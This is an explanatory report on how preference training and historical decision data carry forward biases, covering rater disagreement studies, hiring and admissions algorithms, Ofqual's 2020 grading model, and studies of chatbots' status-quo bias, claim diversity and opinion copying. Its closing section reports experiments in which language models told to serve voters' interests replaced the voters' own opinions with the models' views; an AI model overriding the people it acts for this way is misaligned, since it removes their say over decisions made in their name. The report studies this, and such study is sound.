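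The difficulty is to know which kind of split a developer is looking at. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove that ordinary comparison data cannot settle it if each rater answers once, anonymously, and has to pick a side. An 80/20 split fits at least three different populations:

- everyone prefers x and slips 20% of the time;
- 80% firmly prefer x and 20% firmly prefer y;
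- 60% prefer x, while the other 40% have no preference and pick at random.

A developer would want to sharpen the split in the first population and preserve it in the second. In the third, nobody prefers y. A million more comparisons of the same kind would only make the estimate of the 80% more precise.

A developer could distinguish these populations by making two changes to the questions. One is to ask some raters the same question twice. In both the first and the second population, two different raters disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). Raters who slip at random also contradict themselves 32% of the time, but raters with firm views never do. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between how often raters disagree with each other and how often they contradict themselves measures lasting disagreement. The other change is to let raters abstain, which reveals who has no preference.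 In simulations, a developer needed both changes to choose reliably between ignoring a split, personalising the answers and asking for more information.

The simulations used artificial data built to match the theory, and real ratings will be messier. A rater who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make a mistake look like a firm opinion. Raters who misread the task will also disagree consistently, and Saravanan and colleagues accept that not every persistent disagreement reflects a difference in values.

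Pooled comparisons also conceal who disagrees. An 80/20 split could mean that every group divides 80/20, or that one group, a fifth of the population, unanimously opposes the rest. *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, argues that no amount of pooled data can distinguish such cases. In its simulation, two groups were designed to have sharply opposing preferences over five attributes of an answer. A single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons predicted the pooled results well, with a mean squared error of 0.008, but its error for the preferences within each group was 0.06 to 0.07, about eight times as large. In a second test, the error within groups was only 1.08 times the pooled error when the groups were alike, and the ratio rose to 4.32 as they diverged. A developer who checks only the pooled error would not know whether the groups were alike or divided.

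Comparisons also leave out how strongly people feel. If 55% of people mildly prefer x and the other 45% find it insulting, the data look the same as if the 55% cared deeply and the 45% barely cared. Halpern and colleagues conclude that pooled comparisons cannot reliably identify the answer best for people overall, even when there are only two answers.

Fixing part of this problem may take little extra data. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from each rater, instead of one, can be enough to work out which types of rater exist and how common each type is, under fairly mild assumptions. But the developer has to know which comparisons came from the same person, and public datasets often lack the necessary information. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes a scarcity of preference data that has several raters per item and keeps each rater's label. The widely used HelpSteer2 dataset contains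 only pooled scores, with no rater identities. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so nobody can compare two people's judgements of the same item.

### Several acceptable answers

Forcing raters to choose one answer also hides cases where they would accept more than one. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, then joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia in 1963. Malaysians have good reasons to give either date, but a system that keeps only the most popular answer drops one of them.

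Twenty Malaysian participants saw prompts about contested local topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt had three machine-written answers, and three participants judged each answer separately as acceptable or not. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three answers were acceptable to most of the participants who judged them. Keeping only the top answer on those prompts would have discarded another that most judges accepted. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three participants accepted a pragmatic answer about office communication, and two of them also accepted an answer about the language's role in national identity.

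The 79% is close to what random approval would produce. Participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw, and if they had approved answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support. The figure mainly shows that people accept answers readily, and is little evidence of whether they agree on which ones. On a stricter count, all three participants accepted the same two or more answers for 21.5% of prompts, compared with about 18% under random approval. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that the discarded answers had merit, although Chua and colleagues present them only as illustrations.

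Picking one winner per prompt also made some answers look much weaker than they were. The answers in third position won on only 14 prompts, but most participants accepted them on 73. Ties exaggerate this gap, because on 44 prompts two or more answers tied for most accepted and an arbitrary rule decided the winner.

Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model. A reward model would probably give two widely accepted answers similar scores, and it would not discard the runner-up outright. But when raters have to choose between answers they find equally acceptable, a slight habit, such as favoring longer replies, can tip the split to 55/45. At β = 0.1, that is enough to cut the losing answer to 12% of replies, even though nobody objected to it.

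## How does learning from past decisions carry old norms forward?

Preference training draws on what raters think now, while models that score job applicants, patients or students mostly draw on older records of an organisation's decisions and what happened to people afterwards. Such a model can copy the old decisions, predict a convenient measure that past inequality has distorted, or score people by their school's results. It also learns very little about the kinds of people the organisation used to turn away, because nobody found out how they would have done.

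### Copying past choices

St George's Hospital Medical School in London automated part of its admissions around 1980. Dr Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to reduce the work of choosing whom to interview, and the school hoped it would also make the choices more consistent. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the British Medical Journal (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), describes how he analysed the way staff made their choices, then adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

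The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. Women and people from racial minorities had a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview purely because of their sex or race.

Two senior lecturers, Aggrey Burke and Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Collier recalls that Franglen responded to the discovery with "It used to be worse". Hansard, the official record of Parliament, confirms in *St George's Medical School* (1988) that the Commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and the school accepted the findings and changed its procedures.

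Franglen had set out to match the panel, so by his own measure the program succeeded. Lowry and Macpherson stress that it introduced no new bias. It did, however, preserve the existing bias. A panel's preferences can shift as members retire, change their minds or lose arguments, but the program kept applying the preferences of 1979, and many of the staff did not know what it contained.

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is a more famous example, though the evidence is weaker. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report, relied on five anonymous sources. From 2014, an Amazon team built 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and taught each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés, which covered ten years and came mostly from men. By 2015, the company had realised that the tool did not rate candidates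 for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

Amazon neutralised the terms it had found, but couldn't be sure the models would not pick up others, and disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides showing gender bias, the tool recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Dastin doesn't make clear whether the models learned from Amazon's hiring decisions or only from applicants' résumés. If they learned only from résumés, they learned what a typical applicant looked like, and a mostly male pool of applicants could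 have produced the bias even if Amazon's past hiring had been fair.

### A stand-in for the real goal

A model can reproduce an old inequality even without copying prejudiced decisions, if its developers train it to predict the wrong thing. Many American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and use commercial software to decide who should get it. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program, using its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients of a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015.

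The program was supposed to find the patients with the greatest health needs. Its developer had trained it to predict each patient's medical costs in the following year, which insurers record in detail. It did not use race, and Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same medical costs.

But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so a correct prediction of their costs understated how ill they were. Among patients at the 97th percentile of risk, the point at which the program automatically selected people for extra help, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8.

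All these patients had insurance, so lack of coverage does not explain the gap in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on other causes, including the difficulty of reaching a clinic or getting time off work, discrimination by doctors, and Black patients' lower trust in a health system that has mistreated them. Spending records carry these effects forward, although nobody at the software company had decided that Black patients deserved less help.

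The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. The simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, which a real program would have to predict, so the models the researchers trained are a better guide to what a developer could achieve. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group under the model trained to predict total costs, and 26.7% under the one trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions.

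Changing the target made the program less effective at finding expensive patients. The highest-risk group accounted for 16.5% of all costs under the cost model and 12.1% under the illness model. A hospital that mainly wants to find expensive patients therefore has a reason to keep the old target, and no statistical test can determine which goal it should pursue. Doctors reviewed many of the program's suggestions but corrected only a small part of the bias. *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* (Scientific American, 2019) reported that the researchers were working with the developer on the problem.

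### Tied to the school's record

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's school exams because of the Covid-19 pandemic. Ofqual, the exam regulator for England, then had to produce grades without exams, including for A-levels, on which universities base their offers of places. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method:

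1. Teachers estimated the grade each student would have got, and ranked the students in each subject.
2. For each subject at each school, a statistical model predicted how many students would get each grade. It started from the school's past results in the subject and adjusted them if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous years' students had.
3. Exam boards gave out the predicted grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

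Suppose nobody at a school has recently got more than a B in chemistry, and this year's class did no better in earlier exams than the classes before it. The model would predict no A grades, so the top student would get a B, even if every teacher expected an A. The model also didn't account for whether a school had been getting better or worse. Ofqual (2020) had decided in May that following such trends carried a "risk of unfairness".

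Ofqual had good reasons for overriding the teachers' estimates. They would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest available, from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and some schools were more generous than others. Ofqual used past results to put every school on the same scale.

Students received their grades on 13 August 2020. The model had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' A-level grades and raised 2.26%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) later calculated in *Grading gaps in summer 2020* that 10.3% of candidates had results that added up to at least three grades below their teachers' estimates. Four days after the results came out, Ofqual announced that each student would get the higher of the teachers' grade and the model's (Taylor, 2020, *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*).

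Taylor, in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, estimated how often a school's history had held back a strong student, putting it at about 0.2% of grades for bright students at schools with historically low results. That share of the 457,420 A-level entries that Noden and colleagues analysed would be about 900. Ofqual knew of the problem beforehand but could not tell which of these grades were wrong, so it left them to an appeals process. The estimate comes from the regulator whose model was being criticised, and it doesn't obviously include students at schools that had recently improved.

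The model did not clearly disadvantage poorer students as a group. Noden and colleagues found no evidence that socio-economic background affected a student's chance of losing three grades or more, once they allowed for school and subjects, but they lacked background information for more than 40% of candidates at independent schools. Those schools benefited from a separate rule for small groups, because they have many small classes and teachers' grades tended to be generous. Ofqual thought statistics were too unreliable for groups of fewer than five students, so it accepted the teachers' grades for them, and for groups of five to 15 it blended teachers' grades with the statistics.

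A model can therefore pass tests for group bias and still treat individual students unfairly. A student who gets a B because older students at the same school got Bs has no way to disprove the prediction. Taylor concluded that the public won't accept a grading process in which students can't affect their grades by showing what they can do, and that a better algorithm would not have changed this.

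### The applicants nobody interviewed

An employer never learns how most of the people it rejected would have performed. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because the outcomes a model needs to learn from are known only for people whom an earlier decision selected. If a firm has rarely interviewed theatre graduates, a model has little evidence about them and may score them low. The firm then continues not to interview them, so it never gets the evidence that could correct the score.

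*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) describes two common ways that developers of hiring tools deal with the missing outcomes. Some train a model to predict whether a recruiter would choose the applicant, which repeats what Franglen did at St George's. Others record every applicant the firm did not interview as a failure. Both methods treat the recruiter's opinion as a fact about the applicant. Li and colleagues instead trained their models only on people the firm had interviewed, to predict who would be hired if interviewed.

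Their data covered 88,666 applications for business and data-analysis jobs at a Fortune 500 company from January 2016 to April 2019. Recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on the online application alone, and nine in ten interviews did not lead to a hire. The researchers trained their models on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then had each model select which later applicants to interview, with the same number of interviews available as the recruiters had. After every 100 applicants, they updated the models with the outcomes they could observe.

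A standard model picks the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired. Li and colleagues compared it with a model that uses an upper-confidence-bound rule, which also gives credit for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

The uncertainty is larger for people whose characteristics are rare in the training data. The score is roughly the most optimistic estimate consistent with the evidence.

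Anna and Ben are two invented candidates. Anna has a profile that the firm has seen hundreds of times. Her estimated chance of being hired if interviewed is 30%, with an uncertainty of 2 percentage points, so her score is 30 + 1.96 × 2 = 33.9. Ben has an unusual background, with an estimated chance of 25% and an uncertainty of 8 points, so his score is 25 + 1.96 × 8 = 40.7. The standard model would select Anna for an interview, but the upper-confidence-bound rule selects Ben, because the firm would learn more from interviewing him and he might be much better than the estimate suggests. If the firm then interviews many people like Ben and hires a quarter of them, the uncertainty falls to 2 points, the next such candidate scores 28.9, and people like Anna come first again. If the firm hires more of them than expected, the estimate rises.

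| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Hired after interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimated) |
| Upper-confidence-bound model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimated) |

Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants. Their share of interviews was about a third of that under the standard model and nearly twice that under the upper-confidence-bound model. Nobody had told either model to pursue diversity. The standard model also chose more women than the recruiters did, so training on a firm's past decisions does not affect every under-represented group in the same way.

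### Estimating what would have happened

The recruiters' 10% hiring rate comes from the firm's records, but the models' rates had to be estimated because the models chose many people whom the firm never interviewed. Li and colleagues estimated those people's outcomes by giving more weight to similar applicants whom the firm did interview. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants with a certain profile and the model would have interviewed all of them, each interviewed applicant counts as 20.

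The method goes wrong if recruiters could see signs of quality that the data leave out, because the one applicant they picked would then be better than the 19 they rejected. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little beyond what the researchers had. They also tested for it, using the fact that the firm assigned applicants to recruiters at random and some recruiters were much more lenient than others. If recruiters could spot hidden quality, the candidates picked by strict recruiters should have done better at interview, but they did not.

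A simpler comparison covers only the people the firm interviewed. The researchers built a model that imitated the recruiters' preferences and compared its top half of interviewees with the standard model's. Among people who were in only one model's top half, the firm had hired 16.7% of those chosen by the standard model and 7.5% of those chosen by the imitation. The same comparison between the upper-confidence-bound model and the imitation gave 16.6% and 6.3%.

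The evidence is weaker for borderline candidates, who were interviewed only because they happened to get a lenient recruiter. The firm hired 8.5% of those with high upper-confidence-bound scores and 6.3% of those with low ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. Together, the tests make it likely that both models would have chosen better than the recruiters, but it is very uncertain whether the hiring rate would have been as high as 27% or 32%.

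The study did not test these models in a live trial. In the simulation, a model could learn only from people whom the recruiters had also interviewed, which slowed its learning. The measure of success also partly reflects past preferences, because interviewers at the firm graded candidates partly on "cultural fit". A model that predicts hiring well will therefore predict the interviewers' tastes along with the candidates' skills. Job performance would be a better measure, but the study had ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Among these, the people recruiters would have favoured most were less likely to get a top rating.

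Li and colleagues also tried hiding race, ethnicity and gender from the upper-confidence-bound model. The Black and Hispanic share of interviewees fell from 24% to 14%, still above the recruiters' figure, while the Asian share rose from 43% to 63%. Most applicants were Asian, and once the model could not see this common trait, their less common education and work histories made them look more unusual. Another version added a quota to the standard model so that interviewees matched the make-up of the applicant pool, but its estimated hiring rate was only about 10%. The researchers attribute this to applying the quota to each batch of 100 applicants, which forced the model to take weak candidates in some batches and pass over strong ones in others.

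The credit for uncertainty does not permanently protect a minority group. When researchers made a minority group's applicants less successful in simulations, the upper-confidence-bound model selected drastically fewer of them. In the real data, its selection of Black and Hispanic applicants did not decline over 16 months, which suggests that they did well enough for the model to keep selecting them.

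### When the norm has moved

A model trained on past decisions applies the standards of that time to present cases. One remedy is to discard the older records. The Australian Human Rights Commission illustrates this with a hypothetical lender whose treatment of women improved between 2015 and 2020. A model trained on the whole period rejects too many suitable women. Training it only on more recent years reduces the problem, but if the lender keeps only the data from 2019 to 2020, the model has too few examples and makes new mistakes about both men and women.

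The illustration uses no real loans, but simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose a lender has six years of records on 600 men and 60 women, spread evenly over the years, and 90% of each group repaid. The typical random error in a group's estimated repayment rate is √(0.9 × 0.1 / n), where n is the number of people in the group. That is 1.2 percentage points for the men and 3.9 for the women. If the lender keeps only the latest year, these errors grow to 3.0 and 9.5 points. The women gain most from dropping the old norm, but their scores also become the least reliable because the lender has records on only ten of them.

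Using recent data also doesn't help if a model has been making the decisions. From 1982, the newest records of initial selection at St George's would have shown the program's own choices, so retraining on them would have taught it the preferences of 1979 again.

A firm can also use the upper-confidence-bound rule, which collects new evidence where the old evidence is thin. Li and colleagues tested this with an extreme simulation in which Black applicants became steadily more successful during 2018, until the firm would have hired all of them. The upper-confidence-bound model quickly began choosing more Black applicants. The standard model took much longer because it rarely chose Black applicants and so had little evidence of their success. However, the firm's standards stayed the same in the simulation while the applicants changed. If interviewers still hold the old norm, extra interviews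 will only produce more decisions that reflect it.

### Compared with human screeners

Many of the biases in these models began with people, so it matters how well people decide without the models. At the firm that Li and colleagues studied, recruiters' preferences hardly predicted which interviewees would be hired. In a study of software engineering jobs that Li and colleagues cite, recruiters spent a median of only 31 seconds on each résumé. Taylor defended the A-level model partly by arguing that teachers' estimates alone might have made social disadvantage worse. Taylor also said that private schools' relative advantage was smaller with the model than without it.

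Lowry and Macpherson report that even St George's had a higher share of students with non-European-sounding names than Westminster Medical School, at 12% compared with 5%. They warn that such figures mean little unless one knows who applied.

A model that beats human recruiters at predicting who will be hired can still be worse for some applicants. Li and colleagues estimate that the standard model tripled the hiring rate but more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic. A firm that looked only at the hiring rate would consider the model a clear improvement.

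### Language models that choose between people

An employer can give two résumés to a general-purpose language model and ask which candidate is better. The model has not learned from that employer's records, so any bias must come from elsewhere, such as its training text, the later stages of training or how the question is asked. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, found a small bias in favour of women, although one might expect the model to favour men for senior jobs, as much of the historical record does.

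Rozado did this audit for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He had 20 language models choose between a man and a woman in 12 situations where being chosen benefits the person, such as a promotion, a mortgage or a university place. Each model saw every pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time, so neither gender had better qualifications overall. Across about 24,000 choices, the models picked the woman 56.4% of the time. When he removed the line stating the candidate's gender but left the names, the figure was 54.1%.

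The tendency was not statistically significant in the two medical scenarios. It disappeared when being chosen was bad for the person, as with layoffs and evictions. In those cases, the models picked the man 51.3% of the time. Differences between ethnic groups were tiny or absent.

The order of the candidates mattered about as much as their gender. In the same favourable situations, the models chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 57.2% of the time. The order had nothing to do with who the candidates were, so this bias came from the way the task was set out, not from a history of discrimination. Rozado also cites an earlier study in which language models favoured women's résumés when they compared two candidates, but came closer to equal treatment when they rated one résumé at a time. An employer could therefore get a different bias from the same model by changing the format of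 the question.

Rozado suggests that the preference for women could come from the models' initial training text or from the people and guidelines that shaped their later training, but his experiments do not test either explanation. The choices were also artificial, since each model had to pick one of two people based on machine-written documents.

Swapping names and labels can reveal only whether a model's output depends on them. It would have exposed the St George's program, which marked people down for their surnames. The health program that Obermeyer and colleagues studied would have passed, because it never used race. A language model that favours words such as "executed" would also pass, because the test puts a man's name and a woman's name on the same résumé. Among real applicants, men use the word more often, so they would benefit more from it.

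## Do today's chatbots favour common opinions and existing arrangements?

In theory, preference training pushes a chatbot towards a single answer. Researchers have tested whether chatbots defend existing policies, how many different claims they make about a topic, whether they copy other people's choices and how their opinions compare with the public's. The results do not all point to the same bias.

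### The same policy, new or already in place

A political staffer asks a chatbot whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advises against pausing them. But if the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

The example appears in *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), a ScholarPeer news report on an experiment by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo in Canada. They published their paper, *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice* (2026), in Environmental Research Communications. Status quo bias means favouring an option because it is already in place.

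The researchers wrote 24 policy dilemmas by combining four topics (animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedoms and equality) with three user roles and two phrasings. They varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100% in one-point steps, and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. This gave 4,800 prompts, which six chatbots answered for a total of 28,800 responses. A separate AI model sorted the responses into "proceed", "backtrack" and "unclear", and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

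The chatbots advised going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and 34% when it was new. The choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2% of the variation in the answers, so a user would have gained little by switching chatbots. Two newer models from 2026 showed the same pattern.

The study's best-known figure is an odds ratio of 7.5, which is easy to misread. Odds are the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of anything else. A 70% chance means odds of 0.70/0.30 = 2.33, and a 34% chance means odds of 0.34/0.66 = 0.52. The first odds are about 4.5 times the second, although 70% is only about twice 34%.

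The study's figure is higher than 4.5 probably because its statistical model compares the two framings within similar dilemmas before averaging. For example, if half the dilemmas involve a small sacrifice and half a large one, chatbots might back 57% of new plans in the first half and 11% in the second. Multiplying the odds by 7.5 in each half gives 91% and 48% support for existing plans. Overall support is then 34% for new plans and about 70% for existing ones, as in the study.

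The chatbots discussed in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) favoured the status quo in at most 68% of responses. They backed 70% of existing plans and rejected at most 66% of new ones. An adviser who ignored what was already in place would score 50%, because every dilemma was presented with the plan framed both as existing and as new. The article overstates the difference when it reports that models were "7.5 times more likely" to advise staying the course than changing, since that would mean favouring the status quo in 88% of responses.

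Some preference for existing policies may be reasonable, since somebody was presumably persuaded to adopt them and repealing them takes effort. The chatbots may also tend to answer "no". PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models leaned towards "no" even when researchers reworded the question so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant before. In the turbine example, "no" favours the status quo both times, so this tendency alone could explain the result.

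A habit of saying "no" probably doesn't explain the whole experiment. The University of Waterloo's own account, *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), reports that the models said "yes" to 70% of existing plans. If most prompts asked whether to continue a plan, such a habit would have narrowed the gap between existing and new plans.

Earlier models behaved similarly. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) adapted a 1988 experiment in which people were more likely to choose an option if it was described as the current arrangement. Each of 24 simulated people divided a budget between car safety and highway safety four times, with a different split described as the current one each time. All the models tested showed considerable status quo bias, although GPT-4o showed less than the others.

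### Cars, recipes and public budgets

The Waterloo study used 54,888 prompts and 11 models in all, and the policy dilemmas were its controlled part. Its more everyday questions gave mixed results. The researchers found no strong sign of status quo bias in recipes, 40% of which were vegetarian or vegan, or in home heating, where the chatbots recommended heat pumps 21% of the time. These null results are weaker evidence than the policy result because other things besides the framing could vary.

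Chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to a user whose old car was electric, though the researchers call this result tentative. They also recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where such cars dominate new sales, than to users in Canada. In both countries, however, the chatbots recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them.

The Norwegian result is more likely to reflect advice that lags behind a quickly changed market than a preference for the local majority's choice. A chatbot that exaggerated the majority's choice would recommend electric cars more often than Norwegians buy them. The advice may lag because much of the training text is older than the change in the market. If so, historical-data bias would work against a view that most people there already hold.

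However, chatbots do not always reproduce existing arrangements. In *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas. Pensions take roughly 40–45% of European social spending, but on average the models gave them 15.3% in Spain and 14.1% in Germany. They gave housing about four times its real share and employment about twice its real share.

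The experiment covered only 48 budgets, six for each combination of model and country, and its design may have pushed the models away from current spending. The prompt described problems such as Spain's housing crisis and youth unemployment, and it listed areas such as education and the environment that are not in the reference ranges for social spending. GPT-4o gave pensions about 8%, close to the 8.3% that an even split among 12 areas would produce. But these features probably cannot explain all of the difference, and Claude, the model closest to actual spending, still gave pensions only 25.6% in Spain.

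The prompts told the models the total budget and the country's problems, while the Waterloo prompts stated which policy was already in place. So chatbots may defend an arrangement mainly when a user tells them it exists. Nobody has tested this directly by giving the same models the same budget with and without the current figures.

### How many different claims do chatbots make?

A chatbot that takes no side can still favour common views by repeating the same few points. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models*, measured the variety of claims that 27 models made about 155 topics, including people and events from 12 countries:

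1. They inserted each topic into 200 prompt templates from real conversations with ChatGPT and collected about 1.7 million responses.
2. A language model split the responses into about 70 million separate claims.
3. A second program grouped claims with the same meaning. Two claims had the same meaning if each implied the other. This rule separates "Claude Shannon is the father of information theory" from its denial, even though the two sentences look almost identical.
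4. The researchers calculated the diversity of the claims with a formula that ecologists use for species.

If p is the share of all claims that belong to a given group, the formula is

diversity = e^(−Σ p ln p)

The result is an effective number of claims. A model that makes four claims equally often scores 4. If one claim takes up 97% of its output and the other three take up 1% each, it scores about 1.2. Mentioning a rare point occasionally therefore adds little to the score.

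| Source | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model, from memory | 940 |
| Average model, with retrieval | 1,596 |
| Top 20 Google results | 2,333 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
| Top 40 Google results | 3,111 |

In retrieval, a program finds relevant passages, here from the top 20 search results, and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Every model's output was less varied than the 40 web pages, but GPT-5 and the best models with retrieval roughly matched the 20 pages. GPT-5 scored about 16% below the 40 pages. The paper's figure of 18.6% is how far the 40 pages scored above GPT-5. The search figures have wide margins of error, and Wright and colleagues think they understate the variety on the web, because 20 or 40 pages capture a smaller share of the web's variety than 200 responses capture of a model's.

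Larger models produced a narrower range of claims. Small models scored 1,130 for diversity, medium-sized ones about 910 and large ones 724. The researchers suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same likely claims. But the measure does not check whether a claim is true or relevant, so if small models invent more facts, those inventions raise their scores. The scores alone are therefore not a good reason to choose a small model.

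Variety has increased since 2023 in three of the four model families, most sharply in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. It mostly stayed flat in the Qwen models and fell in the largest Llama models. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so the study doesn't show whether the improvement has continued. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, a 2026 ICML paper, still found that leading models often reduce a large set of valid answers to a small standard set.

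A user can recover some variety by asking a second chatbot, because the models in Wright and colleagues' study made quite different claims. This would have helped much less with the Waterloo dilemmas, where the chatbots mostly shared the same bias.

### English sources and local ones

Retrieval helped more for countries whose search results were more varied (a correlation of 0.73). It also helped more on topics about the United States than on those about many other countries, probably because the researchers searched from the United States.

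Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. For five of eight countries, the models reproduced a significantly wider range of claims from the English articles. The other three countries showed no clear difference. A chatbot can therefore leave out a fact that a country's own historians and journalists consider important if few people have written about it in English.

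The models answered English prompts, so some advantage for English sources is unsurprising. Longer English articles would also give the models more claims to match. Portuguese prompts might produce a different selection, but this test did not measure that. The gap still matters, whatever its cause, to people who rely on English answers to learn about Brazil.

### Copying what most people choose

The studies so far infer a pull towards common views from what the models produce. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, instead told models what people prefer and checked whether the models copied those preferences. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that one Tenit was worth the same as one Tana, but that people preferred one of the currencies, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas.

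The models then chose between a lottery and a certain payment. The lottery paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances, so it was always worth 10. The certain payment was 10, 8 or 5 units of one currency. When it was 10, following the crowd cost nothing, and 37.5% of the simulated participants took the payment in the popular currency but not in the other. When it was 5, taking it halved the expected winnings, but 17% still made the same pair of choices.

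Favouring the popular currency may be reasonable, since people might know something that the prompt leaves out. So the researchers ran a second version in which people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas. Anyone who thought the currencies equal would make that choice, so it isn't evidence that people prefer Tenits. The models still favoured the chosen currency, about as strongly as before. In every GPT-4o explanation the researchers reviewed, the model treated the currency of the larger sum as the one people liked.

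The number of people in a study made almost no difference either. In a third experiment, the models read about people who avoided bets with possible losses or accepted them readily, then decided whether to take similar bets. They copied the behaviour of 43 people about as closely as that of 10,583. A small group can therefore have as much influence as a large one if a prompt describes it as "most people" in an experiment.

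A final experiment gave the models scientific papers that described an excessive fear of losses as a bias. Given an abstract that reported a strong bias, GPT-4o weighted losses about 79% more heavily than gains, compared with about 9% with no paper. This is weaker evidence of copying, because the models may just have been following the prompt's instruction to answer using only the text provided.

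Yechiam and Tarabeih tested only GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5, both now old, and used imaginary money. The format also affected the results: when GPT-4o judged all the bets together in a follow-up test, people's reported behaviour affected its choices only where gains and losses were equal, so copying people did not lower its expected payoff.

### Whose majority?

Chatbots' political opinions complicate the idea that they follow the majority. An early study by Santurkar and colleagues (2023) examined whose opinions language models reflect. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) cites it among several studies that found political bias in language models. According to Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán, Rozado gave 11 political tests to 24 conversational models in 2024. Models leaned left after fine-tuning and preference training, while models without that training did not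 answer consistently.

Fulay and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku to vote yes or no on contested American policies, and again the answers were more often liberal than conservative. They then created 100 fictional American voters and compared two ways of voting on their behalf, based on an old debate about elected representatives. A delegate votes as the people they represent would, while a trustee votes for what seems best for those people, even if they disagree.

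As delegates, the models predicted each voter's choice. As trustees, they scored how well off the voter would be after a "yes" or a "no", in the short and long term, and voted for the option with the higher total. The table shows how often the votes on contested policies matched the model's own default answer, with trustees giving the most weight to the long term.

| Model | As delegate | As trustee |
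|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

Support for more immigration rose from 59% when the model predicted voters' opinions to 92% when it was told to serve their interests. The gap between the two methods was largest for Republican and low-income voters. GPT-4o wrote the voters' biographies, so the 59% is a prediction about invented people, not a survey result. But the comparison shows how an instruction to serve someone's interests can replace that person's opinion with the model's.

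A user who wants expert advice may welcome a move away from the majority view. When experts largely agreed, as on vaccination or the need to cut carbon emissions, the trustee votes moved towards the experts' position, which was also the models' default. Support for limiting emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. But the same method also moved votes on contested questions towards the model's opinion.

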